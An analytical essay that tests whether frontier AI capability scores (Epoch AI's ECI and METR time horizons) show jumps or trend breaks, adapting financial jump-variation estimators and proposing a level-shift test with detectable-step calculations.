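Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful test of the frontier's shape. It fitted eight curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the length of software task a model can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML. The curves range from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

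A curve with more free parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the first few models, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. It ranked the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. To check how much the ranking depended on particular data points, Epoch AI then dropped single models, or blocks covering a tenth of the days, and counted a curve as a serious rival if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

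Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so the study is stronger evidence that progress accelerated than that it jumped. The separate lines also had an advantage because Epoch AI specified which models belonged on each, while the break in another candidate, a line with a single bend, had to be estimated from the data.

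WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. A lack of data may also explain the result, since the index covers only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error, so progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

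An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-mini, and estimated that the ECI record rose 90% faster after that. The early date fits the rapid progress of non-reasoning models that year. It could also be partly an artefact, because a trend line that can change slope but not jump has to steepen before a jump to fit it.

### GPT-4 and the missing models of 2022

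GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the current index, and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 113.0. The gap of about 13 points looks twice as large as any later step, but that version of GPT-3.5 Turbo came out three months after GPT-4.

In the earlier version of the index, which included models from before 2023, the original GPT-3.5 of March 2022 scored 118.6 and GPT-4, released a year later, scored 125.8. That gain of about seven points in a year is only slightly more than the older trend of 6 points a year. The intervals were also wide enough to overlap, at 104–122 for GPT-3.5 and 115–133 for GPT-4.

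GPT-4's score may be too high. OpenAI's June 2023 update scores 121.9 on the current index, 4.3 points below the March version. The update may be a weaker model, but the two intervals overlap, and the difference could also arise if the March version scored high by chance.

The year after GPT-4's release provides some evidence for a real jump. GPT-4 held the record for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. A jump would look like a large step followed by a plateau. But a straight line from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 passes only about three points below GPT-4's score, well within the error of that score. The long lead also shows how far OpenAI was ahead of other companies, not how abruptly its own models improved.

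The current data can't settle the question, because Epoch AI's older trend line starts with GPT-4 and so has no earlier points to compare GPT-4 with.

### The first reasoning models

Whether o1-mini broke the trend depends on which trend it is compared with. Its score of 136.6 was within Epoch AI's 90% range for the older trend, which ran from 127.3 to 137.7 on the day o1-mini was released. Three months later, the range had risen to 129–139, and o1 scored 142.7. Even the lower end of o1's own interval was above that range.

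The older range makes o1-mini look less unusual than it did at the time, because Epoch AI drew the range using models released up to February 2025. In September 2024 a forecaster would have had only the first five records in the table. A line through those five rises by 2.3 points a year and predicts 129.2 for o1-mini's release date, with a 90% range of 125.6 to 132.8. On that basis o1-mini was already a clear break, scoring almost four points above the top of the range, though this simpler range is too narrow because it ignores errors in the individual scores.

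The faster pace of non-reasoning models in 2024 doesn't explain the rise either. Their trend line, which rises 11 points a year, reaches about 135.2 on the day o1 came out, more than seven points below o1's score.

By contrast, the gain from o1-mini to o1 was not unusual for the new reasoning trend. The score rose by 6.0 points in 96 days, and the trend accounts for 3.7 of them. The remaining 2.3 points are about 1.3 standard errors if the errors in the two scores are independent. The published intervals are asymmetric, and using only the sides that would narrow the gap between the two scores raises this to 1.7 standard errors, which is still not significant.

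The shift was therefore between the two groups of models. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the older one, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Pooling all the models makes the gap easier to see than comparing any single pair, because the errors of more than twenty models partly average out.

A level shift in a series of releases is still not a jump in the sense used for prices. OpenAI released o1-mini (136.6) and a preview of o1 (135.8) on the same day, 84 days after the old record of 130.0 was set. It released the full o1 in December. The index has no other scores for reasoning models during the climb. If OpenAI published scores for its internal models, they might show a steady rise through the low 130s during the summer of 2024, or they might show that the first successful training run added most of the gain at once.

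### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave selected organisations access to find flaws in their software. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

The reasoning line was at about 159.5 on the ECI when Mythos was released, with an upper limit of 164. At 14 points a year, a general lead of seven months would have put Mythos at about 168. Epoch AI had published no score, but Todd cites an outside estimate of around 161 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and notes that it is probably slightly too high. Mythos was therefore roughly on trend in general ability, and any jump was confined to narrower skills.

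On Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses a different and probably larger set of tests, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and to long tasks that a model does alone, while high scores on Epoch AI's index depend more on mathematics. If so, a model that improved mainly at programming would rise more on Anthropic's index than on Epoch AI's.

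With so few models, the size of the acceleration depends heavily on which model marks the start of the new trend. Anthropic calculated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before if the trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. The higher figure comes almost entirely from Mythos.

Todd considered four explanations for the step. First, Mythos could be a fluke, perhaps exaggerated because Anthropic was catching up after being behind on the ECI. Second, Anthropic could have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring forward later progress without raising the long-run rate. Mythos's price was about five times its predecessor's, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Third, models could be learning general skills for long tasks. Fourth, AI could already be speeding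 up Anthropic's research enough to matter. By one estimate Todd cites, AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, but this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times because research also needs compute. Todd found the first two explanations most plausible.

Reports of serious software flaws did jump. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. This is strong evidence that the model was useful, but little evidence of how abruptly its ability to find flaws appeared, because many organisations got access to it at about the same time and could all work through years of undiscovered flaws at once.

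### Claude Fable 5.2 and a moving scale

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's newsletter two days later. Extending the reasoning line from the September data gives a forecast of 167.9 for that day, with an upper limit of 173.9. The score is about six points above the forecast, or five months ahead of it, and so close to the upper limit that rounding alone could put it on either side. The limit should be slightly higher, because Epoch AI's formula leaves out the sampling error in a line fitted to only 13 models.

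The two figures are comparable only if the scale stayed the same, and it may not have. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166 in Lee's analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November Epoch AI gave it 169. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, rose from 161.1 in the September data to 162 in Lee's analysis.

If every score near the top rose by three points, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the scale used for the forecast. If instead the scale stretched above GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixes at 150, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 170. Either figure is only two or three points above the forecast and well inside its range. Or Epoch AI may have just added new test results for GPT-6 Astra while the rest of the scale barely moved, which would leave Fable 5.2 at the upper limit of the range. A full table of November scores would show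 which of these happened.

Revisions of this kind are normal. Epoch AI adds new benchmarks to the index, including seven in one batch in the summer of 2026. In early 2026, it also began crediting each model with its best result across settings instead of giving each setting a separate score, according to the AI news site Aigazine. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in the earlier version of the index, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the September data.

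Comparing Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the index avoids the problem and gives a difference of five points. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the trend accounts for 1.5 to 2.6 of those points. If both scores are about as uncertain as Claude Fable 5's was in June, the remaining gain is only about one standard error.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 about a week later. The tie makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's score was luck, because both companies would have had to be lucky at the same time. It also makes it less likely that the score came from a breakthrough only Anthropic had made, because a competitor could hardly have copied it in days. But the tie doesn't rule out an error that raises both scores, such as overestimating how hard the newest benchmarks are.

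A total score can also hide where a gain occurred. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores is as large as the step to o1. As for practical usefulness, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

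### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes each model's 50% time horizon, the length of software tasks that the model completes half the time. Until about 2024 this horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's 2026 revision, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. At that rate the horizon grows more than tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the earlier rate.

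The estimates for recent models are too imprecise to show a jump. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Ten weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Each interval spans about three and a half doublings, or at least a year of progress at the recent rate.

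The increase from 4.8 to 12 hours is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 0.6 or 0.7 on the recent trend. The excess is about half a standard error if the errors are independent. METR notes that errors are somewhat smaller when comparing two models, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but the errors would have to be about a quarter of their stated size for the excess to be significant.

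The intervals are wide because METR has few very long tasks. Cotra, who works there, adds that METR often had to estimate how long these tasks take people instead of timing them. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen the horizon considerably. Companies also train their models on similar tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were writing in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

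Results at a stricter success rate suggest that some of the apparent leap was noise. Todd reports that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for tasks it completes half the time, but on the trend or slightly below it for tasks it completes 80% of the time. A general gain in ability should have raised both measures.

The unit can also distort the timing of an acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

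The horizon would rise quickly through the flat stretch even if models' ability rose steadily. If the horizon doubled every four months up to Opus 4.5, it was about 36 minutes in November 2024 and 9 minutes in March 2024. The best models would then have crossed much of the flat stretch in 2024, just when the horizon's growth seemed to accelerate. The time horizon is therefore weaker independent evidence for the acceleration in the ECI. But the flat stretch can't explain why growth stayed fast after 2024, when horizons had passed 30 minutes.

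### What unreleased models add

For the AI frontier, the closest equivalent to trade-by-trade prices is a record that includes the models a company builds but doesn't release. METR had a chance to study such a record at Anthropic, where its staff worked from August to October 2026 and saw benchmark results for internal models, along with data on training compute and AI use.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the index, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled in speed, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or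 3.

The internal models matter most for the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that progress stepped up once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. With the internal models included, that conclusion no longer holds, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. In price data, apparent jumps usually turned out on closer inspection to be short, steep climbs. At Anthropic, an apparent level shift turned out to be a trend break, which matters more to a forecaster because the extra progress continues to accumulate.

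The public data show a similar pattern for Anthropic. On Epoch AI's index, the company's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5. Some of the speedup was catching up, because Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind the record and Fable 5 set a new one.

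The frontier as a whole has accelerated less, if at all. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The record series in the table also gives 1.4 if the break is at GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, with scores rising about 13 points a year before it and 18 after it. But GPT-5 Pro is the model furthest below the trend line. If the break is two months earlier, at GPT-5, the rate is 15 points a year on both sides.

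METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers can partly check the benchmark analysis, but they have to trust METR on the rest of its case.

METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a much larger role than Todd estimated in the spring, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that the finding surprised METR's own team, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI's effect on research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),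 METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Was the speed-up of 2024 temporary?

Epoch AI links the faster trend to reasoning models but can't isolate a single cause. Within a few months, companies began letting models produce long chains of reasoning, using more computation for each answer, and training models much more by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the successful ones. The acceleration may also partly reflect what the benchmarks measure. Both the ECI and the time horizon use many tasks whose answers a computer can check, so a method that works best on such tasks would make both rise faster. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures would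 be.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace is probably a temporary result of scaling up reinforcement learning. When this training used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could increase it many times over at little extra cost. Once the training takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It also mentions a theory that the gains come mainly from using more computation on each answer, which cost would also limit.

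On this view, the speed-up would still leave a lasting gain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times as long as after two years of doubling every seven months, or about two years ahead of the slower trend. On a plot covering a decade with only a few models, that gain would look like a jump, even though it built up over two years.

A commenter on the post suggested that the slowdown had already begun for reliable performance. On the 80% time horizon, the commenter saw little progress after GPT-4, then a rapid rise as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and then, after o3 in April 2025, a return to roughly the earlier slope at a higher level. This would be a shift in level without a lasting change in trend. The post's author found the pattern interesting but wanted to wait for more models, because the 50% horizon showed no such clear slowdown.

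The ECI shows no sign of a slowdown either. The last three records in the September data, from March to June 2026, are all above the reasoning line, and Fable 5.2 is above it in November even after a correction of three or four points for possible rescaling. A temporary boost from reinforcement learning may have been running out while AI's growing contribution to research replaced it. In that case, the records would stay close to one straight line, and benchmark scores alone could not show that the causes of progress had changed.

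## What happens when the price estimator is applied to AI scores?

The price estimator gives no usable answer for AI scores. For the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, the estimated jump share is 15%, −31% or 100%, depending on how the same scores are prepared. The method measures jumps against the continuous random movement of a price, and AI progress has no clear equivalent. Comparing several models released before a date with several released after it works better, but with current scores it can only detect steps as large as several months of progress.

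### RV and BV for 13 record-setting models

The 13 scores in Epoch AI's September data give twelve steps. Epoch AI's trend line rises by about 14.2 points a year. The last column of the table shows each step minus the rise expected from that trend over the days since the previous record.

| New record-holder | Days since last record | Step, ECI points | Step minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96 | 6.03 | 2.30 |
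| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 1.96 | −2.08 |
| o3 | 16 | 2.43 | 1.81 |
| o3-pro | 55 | 0.45 | −1.69 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 2.49 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 0.29 | −2.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 2.77 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 2.01 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 1.15 | −1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 2.33 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.16 | 1.26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.77 | −1.06 |

The squares of the twelve raw steps add up to an RV of 81.6. The products of neighbouring steps add up to 40.7, and multiplying this by the two scaling factors, $\pi/2$ and 12/11, gives a BV of 69.7. The estimated JV is $1-69.7/81.6$, or about 15%.

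This looks plausible and is close to the 12% that 15-minute prices gave for the average Dow Jones stock. But it depends on the step to one model, o1, which contributes 36.4 of the 81.6. Without that step, the estimate falls to −10%.

Extending the series back to GPT-4 adds five more steps, including the largest, the 6.6-point step to o1-mini. This should raise the estimate, but it falls to −18% because the steps to o1-mini and o1 are adjacent. BV multiplies them together and so counts the pair as a burst of volatility.

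| Scores used | Steps | RV | BV | Estimated JV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 reasoning records | 12 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 15% |
| Same, without the step to o1 | 11 | 45.3 | 49.9 | −10% |
| All 18 records since GPT-4 | 17 | 129.9 | 153.2 | −18% |
| 13 reasoning records, trend removed | 12 | 27.9 | 36.7 | −31% |
| 13 reasoning records, carried forward daily | 635 | 81.6 | 0 | 100% |
| 13 reasoning records, joined by straight lines, daily | 635 | 1.7 | 2.6 | −54% |

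Chance alone could explain the differences between the first four rows. For twelve returns from a price with steady volatility and no jumps, the usual formula puts the standard error of the estimated JV at about 23 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 6,000 steps, or nearly 900 years at the recent pace of records. The last two rows use the same 13 scores as the first, so their differences from it have another cause.

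### How much of the movement is noise?

The detrended steps mostly alternate between gains and losses, which is the pattern noise would produce. The covariance formula that Christensen and colleagues use for share prices estimates the noise from this pattern. The products of neighbouring detrended steps add up to −15.8. Dividing by 11 and reversing the sign gives a noise variance of 1.43, or a typical error of 1.2 ECI points.

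Epoch AI's published intervals imply a typical error of about 1.4 points, so two quite different methods nearly agree. However, the first three products make up almost three-quarters of the total, and the other eight alone would give an estimate of 0.7 points.

Independent errors of 1.2 points alone would give an expected RV of about 34, more than the 27.9 that remains after removing the trend. Noise could therefore explain all the movement around the trend line. Skipping a step when multiplying, Huang and Tauchen's remedy for noise in prices, leaves the estimated JV at about −30%. It stays negative because eleven of the twelve detrended steps are between 1.0 and 2.3 points in size. BV is scaled for normally distributed steps, which vary more in size, so it comes out too high when the sizes are this similar.

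The formula can count real differences between models as noise, though. In a market, a recorded price that is too high for one trade and back to normal at the next probably contains an error. But an AI model can really be better than the trend, and its successor, perhaps from another company, can really be worse, which produces the same alternating steps as noise. Rerunning the models would help distinguish the two, because a real difference would remain and an error due to random answers would not.

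### Why the estimates conflict

If each record is carried forward until the next, every change is a step. The score changes on only twelve of the 635 days, and no two of those days are adjacent. BV multiplies the changes on adjacent days, so every product is zero, BV is zero, and the estimated JV is 100%. Any series of records at least two days apart would give the same result, whatever the scores.

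Epoch AI also joined the records with straight lines, so that a run of frequent releases wouldn't automatically look like faster progress. On the same 13 scores, this version gives a JV of −54%. The factor $\pi/2$ in BV again makes JV negative. On a straight line, every daily change equals the one before it, so the product of two neighbouring changes equals the square of either, and the factor makes BV 57% larger than RV. The changes of slope at each record reduce this excess slightly.

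RV also falls from 81.6 to 1.7 because a smooth trend behaves like the drift in a share price, not the diffusion. A straight line that rises by 24.7 points has an RV of about 51 when sampled in twelve equal steps but about 1 when sampled daily, and its quadratic variation is zero.

Jump variation (JV) is the wrong measure for AI progress even with perfect data, because it doesn't show how much of the progress came from jumps. Suppose ability rises smoothly except for one jump of a hundredth of a point. The smooth trend adds nothing to quadratic variation, so the true JV is 100%. If ability never jumps, JV is zero divided by zero. Ability might also have a random component like a price's diffusion, since research has lucky and unlucky weeks, but the public record is too sparse to measure it.

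Using only record scores creates another problem, because records can't fall. All the raw steps are positive, so the products of neighbouring steps are positive too, and the covariance formula gives an impossible noise variance of −3.7. Removing the trend avoids this result, but the series still leaves out models that don't set a record, whereas a price series includes every fall. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, scored about two points below the reasoning line and didn't beat Claude Fable 5, so neither affects the line.

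Epoch AI's April study reduced this bias by repeating the analysis with "named releases", meaning the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. Its main conclusions held.

Twelve steps are also far too few for pre-averaging. With $\theta=1$, the window should contain about 3.5 scores, which we round to four, the nearest even number. Each half of the window averages the scores of two models, and the whole window typically covers about five months. On the detrended scores, RV* is 8.5 before the correction for noise, which subtracts 11.5 and leaves −3.0, another impossible value. For a share with 40,000 trades a day, the same correction is tiny.

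### What could fill the gaps between releases?

Researchers can narrow the gap before a model's release by testing another model, but not by rerunning the same one. The other model could be a checkpoint saved during training, a smaller member of the same family or a model that the company never released.

Model families already fill some gaps in the curve of score against size. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day, with ECI scores of 150.0, 145.9 and 141.1. The record rose by 2.5 points that day, while the family's scores spanned 8.9 points. A company could also train models of several sizes with both an old method and a new one. A gain from the new method should then appear at most sizes, whereas a lucky training run would probably affect only one.

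Pairs of related models can help show what a change in training did. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base, scored 139.7. That gain of 6.6 points is as large as the record's step to o1-mini. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained only 1.0 point with its "Thinking" version, although the interval for the original model is more than twelve points wide. These pairs suggest that reasoning training can add a lot in a short time, but we would need scores for the checkpoints in between to tell whether the gain was sudden or gradual.

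### A test that fits AI scores

A better test asks how far scores moved up at a particular date, beyond what the trend explains. Let $y_i$ be the score of model $i$, $t_i$ its release date and $T$ the suspected date of the jump. The scores follow

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + c\,\max(t_i-T,\,0) + \delta\,s_i + e_i$$

where $s_i$ is one for models released on or after $T$ and zero for earlier ones. The line starts at $a$ and rises at a rate of $b$. A trend break changes the rate by $c$, a level shift adds $\delta$ to every later score, and $e_i$ is the error. The test asks whether $\delta$ is too large to be due to chance. Including $c$ matters because otherwise the model could mistake faster growth for a step.

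The test is closely related to pre-averaging. Suppose the trend is known and one subtracts it from every score. With $m$ models on each side of the date, the estimated level shift is

$$\hat\delta = A^{\text{later}} - A^{\text{earlier}} = 2\,\bar r$$

where each $A$ is the average of $m$ scores and $\bar r$ is the half-window difference that pre-averaging computes for prices, with a window of $2m$ scores. Pre-averaging slides the window along the whole day, while this test uses one window, centred on the date in question. Lee and Mykland's test for individual price jumps works in much the same way, but it also has to allow for diffusion.

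Every score needs to come from the same version of the index. Combining GPT-6 Astra's score in Lee's September analysis with Claude Fable 5.2's November score would make a five-point step look like an eight-point step.

Averaging several runs of each test reduces the random part of $e_i$, but the errors of different models remain related. A mistake about one benchmark's difficulty affects every model tested on it. If GPT-5's results were low by chance, fixing its score at 150 would also push up the scores of the models around it. Subtracting one of these models' scores from another's removes most of that error.

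An error that affects only the models on one side of the date is more harmful. If the ECI's benchmarks happen to favor reasoning models, every reasoning model's score is too high, and adding more reasoning models doesn't help. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each side and none between sides, ten models on each side give less precision than two on each side with independent errors.

One can account for errors from fitting the index without modelling each correlation separately. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) described a new version of the ECI that allows direct comparisons between models. Its standard fit produces 4,000 plausible sets of abilities and difficulties. One can estimate the level shift in each set, and the spread of the 4,000 results shows the uncertainty, including errors that several models share. This spread doesn't cover bias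 in the choice of benchmarks.

The result may still depend on technical choices, such as Epoch AI's decision to change scores of 100% to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) drew attention to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Using 99.99% instead would add 2.3 units of log-odds to each perfect score, or 11 ECI points on a test with ARC-AGI's slope. A model's other scores would dilute the effect, but it could matter most for the newest models, which have the most perfect scores. Anyone who finds a jump should check that it still appears with a different cut-off.

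### How large a step can the test detect?

A noise level of 1.3 points lies between the two estimates above. If the trend is known and the errors are independent, the estimated level shift has a standard error of $1.3\sqrt{2/m}$ points with $m$ models on each side, or 1.84 points with one model on each side.

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate has to exceed 1.645 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true step has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The smallest step that the test reliably detects is therefore

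$$(1.645+0.842)\times 1.84 \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

or about four months of progress at 14.2 points a year. More models on each side reduce this, but having to estimate the trend from the same models roughly doubles it. The table assumes evenly spaced releases.

| Models on each side | Detectable step, trend known | Detectable step, trend estimated from the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points (3.9 months) | Impossible to estimate |
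| 3 | 2.6 points (2.2 months) | 5.5 points (4.7 months) |
| 5 | 2.0 points (1.7 months) | 4.2 points (3.5 months) |
| 10 | 1.4 points (1.2 months) | 2.9 points (2.5 months) |

The last column is the same whether or not the slope also changes, provided that the date lies midway between the two groups.

Detection is harder at the frontier, where the errors are largest. The published intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 imply errors of 1.8 and 2.0 points. If these errors are independent, a step would have to be about 6.6 points, or more than five months of progress, to be detected in a single comparison. But if two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they took the same tests, the 4.6-point figure falls to 3.2.

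These figures apply to a date chosen in advance, such as the start of reasoning models. But people usually notice a step first and test it afterwards. With twelve independent comparisons, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test by luck is 46%. Testing each at the 5%/12 level brings the overall error rate back to about 5%, but it raises the detectable step for a single pair of models from 4.6 to 6.4 points.

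The date is also unreliable when it is estimated from the data. Epoch AI's earlier analysis gave April 2024 for the ECI, before o1-mini's release, but October 2024 for METR's time horizon, after the release.

Simulation can correct for the search more precisely. An analyst generates thousands of artificial histories in which ability rises along a straight line, adds noise to each model's score and keeps only the scores that set records. The analyst then searches each history for the largest apparent step, exactly as in the real data. A step in the real data counts only if it is larger than the largest step in 95% of the artificial histories. The simulation also accounts for the bias from using only records.

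Anthropic's test for acceleration measures a trend break, not a level shift. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model and divides the slope after the split by the slope before it. Its version of the index uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so it may well be more precise than the public one.

### The test on the public record

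The 13 reasoning records include eight dates with at least three models on each side. After removing the trend, the largest upward shift from three models to the next three is 1.4 points, at GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. With noise of 1.3 points, that shift is only 1.3 standard errors, so it isn't significant even without a correction for trying eight dates. With the correction, the test should usually detect a shift of 3.5 points or more if the trend is known. It is less sensitive here because the trend line is fitted to the same models and would absorb part of any shift.

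The result is different for the start of reasoning models. The two trend lines are 4.7 points apart at o1-mini's release. The scatter of the models around the lines implies a standard error of about 1.0 point, so the gap is nearly five standard errors and would remain significant after a correction for searching twenty dates. The older line fits GPT-4 badly, but leaving that model out barely changes the gap.

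The result still has weaknesses. The standard error assumes independent errors, so it would be too small if the benchmarks favoured reasoning models as a group. The calculation also separates models by type rather than strictly by date, because companies kept releasing non-reasoning models until early 2025. Even a significant level shift could be a rapid climb between releases.

### Measuring jumps in years of progress

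AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. This avoids the main problem with JV, because it compares a step with the trend and needs no diffusion. It also allows comparisons between quantities with different units, such as bridge spans and ship speeds. Discover Magazine reported AI Impacts' usual thresholds, which are more than ten years for a moderate discontinuity and more than a hundred for a large one.

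In its 2020 update, AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five that clearly brought between ten and a hundred years. The longer list from AI Impacts (2015) includes argon flashes, which advanced the brightest artificial light by about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The longest bridge spans had eight discontinuities of more than ten years, five of which remained after slight changes to the trend. Penicillin caused no such discontinuity in US deaths from syphilis.

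The collection can't show how common jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts was specifically looking for them. Discover Magazine reported that the group offered people between $50 and $500 for strong examples.

As with the Royal Navy's warships, the choice of trend makes a large difference. AI Impacts calculated that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Land speed records show no discontinuity of more than ten years when measured against a single straight line, but AI Impacts found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years when it divided the records into several straight lines.

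The largest rise in the ECI does not reach AI Impacts' lower threshold. The steps to o1-mini and o1 together put the record roughly a year and a half ahead of Epoch AI's older trend, and about five years ahead of the slower trend through the five records before o1-mini.

It would now be almost impossible for any model to reach that threshold. At 14.2 points a year, ten years of progress is 142 points, while only 108 points separate the weakest model in Epoch AI's table from Claude Fable 5. Because the threshold rises with a field's rate of progress, the measure is useful for comparing AI with the history of other technologies, but less useful for judging how much warning a jump would remove. A step of 4.6 points is only about a thirtieth of AI Impacts' lower threshold, but if a dangerous skill were ten points above the current best score, that step would cut the warning time from eight or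 nine months to less than five.
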